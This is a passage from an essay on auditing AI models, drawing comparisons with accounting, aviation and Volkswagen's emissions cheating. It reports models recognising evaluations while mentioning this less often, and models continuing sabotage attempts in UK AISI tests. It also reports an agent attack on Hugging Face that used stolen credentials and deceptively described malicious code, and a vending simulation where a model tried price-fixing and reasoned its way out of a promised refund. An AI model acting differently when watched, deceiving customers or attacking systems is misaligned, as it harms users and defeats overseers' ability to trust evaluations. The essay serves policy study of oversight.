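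With so few leading developers, supervising their audits would at least be fairly easy. The accounting board can inspect only a small share of each year's audits, but the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could read every audit of a leading developer.

### Who knows what to ask, and who gets hurt

An accountant auditing a company knows in advance what its accounts should contain, and can write to a bank or a customer to confirm a figure. An AI evaluator usually has nobody outside the company to ask how a model behaved in internal use, and so depends on the company for that information. Brundage and colleagues expect this dependence to grow, because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house and may publish less because criminals could use the details. They also expect evaluators to learn less from the final answers of more complex systems.

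The developer's staff have to help with audits, and the Boeing inquiries suggest what can go wrong when they do. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer's safety team may be pressured to narrow the scope of its work or approve a release early. Staff need a duty to report what they know to someone outside the company, and protection when they do.

Inside knowledge also has limits. Boeing's engineers understood the 737 MAX's flight-control software better than anyone, but they misjudged how a surprised pilot would react. An airline captain who knew nothing about the code might have asked about that first. Similarly, a developer may know its model well but have little idea how a lonely teenager or a competent criminal will use it.

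Those users and the people around them don't hire the auditor. Sharma writes of older professions, "While a city commissions the bridge, its citizens suffer the collapse." But Enron's shareholders owned the company that hired Andersen, and they could vote on the auditor and sue it afterwards. Someone who falls ill because a model helped a stranger make a weapon had no say in what the audit covered, and she may never have used the model or had a contract with its developer. Business customers can demand audits, but they will ask first about the failures that would cost them money.

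Airline passengers and people who live under a flight path are in much the same position. This difference is therefore a reason to copy aviation, where a public regulator writes the requirements, more than accounting, where the people harmed have some leverage.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a ledger, which stays the same when an auditor opens it, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect when they were on a test bench and to cut their emissions until the test was over. Hospital staff also behave differently during inspections, though without any deceit. Barnett, Olenski and Jena found in 2017 that 7.03% of patients admitted to American hospitals during unannounced accreditation visits died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training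 without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

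These scores depend partly on whose conversations the models read. All the models tended to find Claude's conversations more natural than those of GPT or Gemini, which could change the order of the ranking. Since Li and colleagues asked each model directly, their results don't measure how often a model notices a test without being asked, or what it does after noticing one.

The UK AI Security Institute compared noticing with mentioning. Its results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in the model's system card in February 2026, covered simulated work inside an AI company:

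| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newest model was the best at recognizing tests but the least likely to mention them in its reasoning. An evaluator who searched that reasoning for the word "test" would have concluded that models were recognizing tests less often.

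Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model often said in preliminary tests that it thought it was being tested. Apollo had found no egregious misbehaviour, but decided that without substantial further experiments its results would not be evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent being tested, the model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, but changed little on other measures. That could mean it behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. Anthropic suggests another possibility, that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it would also wonder this when dealing with a real criminal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation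 Awareness* (2026) summarises studies on both sides. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on models that anyone can download, the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers.

An audit may understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises four tests out of five, the auditor will see shortcuts in 2% of her tests, a fifth of the true rate. Li and colleagues point out that an audit can also overstate the rate, since a model may behave badly in a simulation precisely because nobody can get hurt.

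Good results are the hardest to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute placed models partway through an attempt to sabotage research and observed whether they continued. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution about its results, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. Opus 4.7 may be better behaved, but its score alone isn't enough to show that.

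Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks to pursue any long-term goal. But Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

Researchers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The equivalent for an AI model is to read records of what it did in real work. Those records belong to the developer, and a narrow audit scope can exclude them even when it allows unlimited tests. That exclusion will matter more as models get better at recognizing tests.

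### AI agents that read the evidence

There may also be far too many records for people to read. The transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in often ran to millions of tokens each. METR and Redwood used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the agent analysing the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it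 suggested that the first agent might have been too harsh, since the attacker had approval from the other agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The researchers saw no sign that their analysts lied, but said they might not have noticed if they had. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Greenblatt thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than better models are helping people understand them.

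Accountants have a milder version of this problem. They may use the work of a client's own internal auditors, but they have to test it and can't rely on it for the most difficult judgements. METR and Redwood tried to follow a similar rule by checking the most important claims by hand. This was hard because a snippet of an agent's reasoning often made no sense without pages of context.

OpenAI also controlled which model did the reading and how fast it could run. It used this control generously, raising the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million over the three visits. A model from another developer would be less likely to share Sol's biases, but OpenAI probably wouldn't send its secret transcripts to a competitor. Evaluators could instead run a downloadable model on OpenAI's computers, if they could find one good enough.

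AI agents can also help safety auditors examine more of the available material than financial auditors, who usually test only a sample of transactions. Three researchers with AI agents could search about 1,300 transcripts for anything that seemed odd, including things nobody had asked about. METR says that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

### Testing without a commission

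Outsiders not hired by the companies exposed the misconduct at both Wirecard and Volkswagen. At Wirecard, journalists and investors who bet against the shares raised the alarm years before the auditor did. AI is better suited to outside investigation than most industries. Outsiders could not test MCAS on a 737 MAX themselves, but anyone with an account can question a released model. Li and colleagues tested the closed models with only ordinary paid access, and they published their tools so that others could repeat the tests on newer models.

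Unlike most other inspectors, evaluators can also repeat a test on a subject that hasn't changed. The engineers who rechecked factory chimneys in Gujarat came back days or weeks later, when the smoke might have been different. An evaluator can run the same version of a model a thousand times and change only one sentence of its instructions.

A test by Andon Labs, described in Anthropic's system card, shows why that is useful. Andon had Opus 4.6 run a vending machine business for a simulated year to measure its capability. The model made more money than any previous model, but it also tried to fix prices with competitors. It promised one customer a $3.50 refund and then reasoned its way towards not sending it. Because the transcript recorded everything the model did, the test also produced evidence about its honesty. The instructions had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise profits,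 and Anthropic was unsure how much this mattered. Someone with access to the model could test this by deleting that instruction and running the simulation again.

The law and the developers' own rules make such testing risky for researchers. In early 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* that the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research on weaknesses in their models. A company could suspend a researcher's account, usually with no formal appeal, and might also sue under American laws against unauthorised access to computers and breaking digital locks. Some companies promised protection to people who reported ordinary security flaws, but generally not to those who showed that a model gave racist or dangerous answers.

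Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise voluntarily not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend those researchers' accounts or block their work (a technical safe harbor). After seeing an early draft, OpenAI widened its protections to cover research on model safety, though those terms may have changed since. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending targeted safe harbors, limited to people who follow established good practice.

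The legal promise is easier to give because a company can decide after the event whether someone acted in good faith. Its filters have to allow or block a request immediately, and a researcher who tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack types much the same things as an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could review researchers in advance, but even that review would be hard now that models are so much better at hacking. When METR's researchers ran into OpenAI's filters while working in its offices, OpenAI had to switch the filters off before the analysis could go ahead, but a graduate student working at home has nobody to ask to do this.

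An outsider also cannot test a model that the developer keeps internal. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no safe harbor would have given outsiders access to it.
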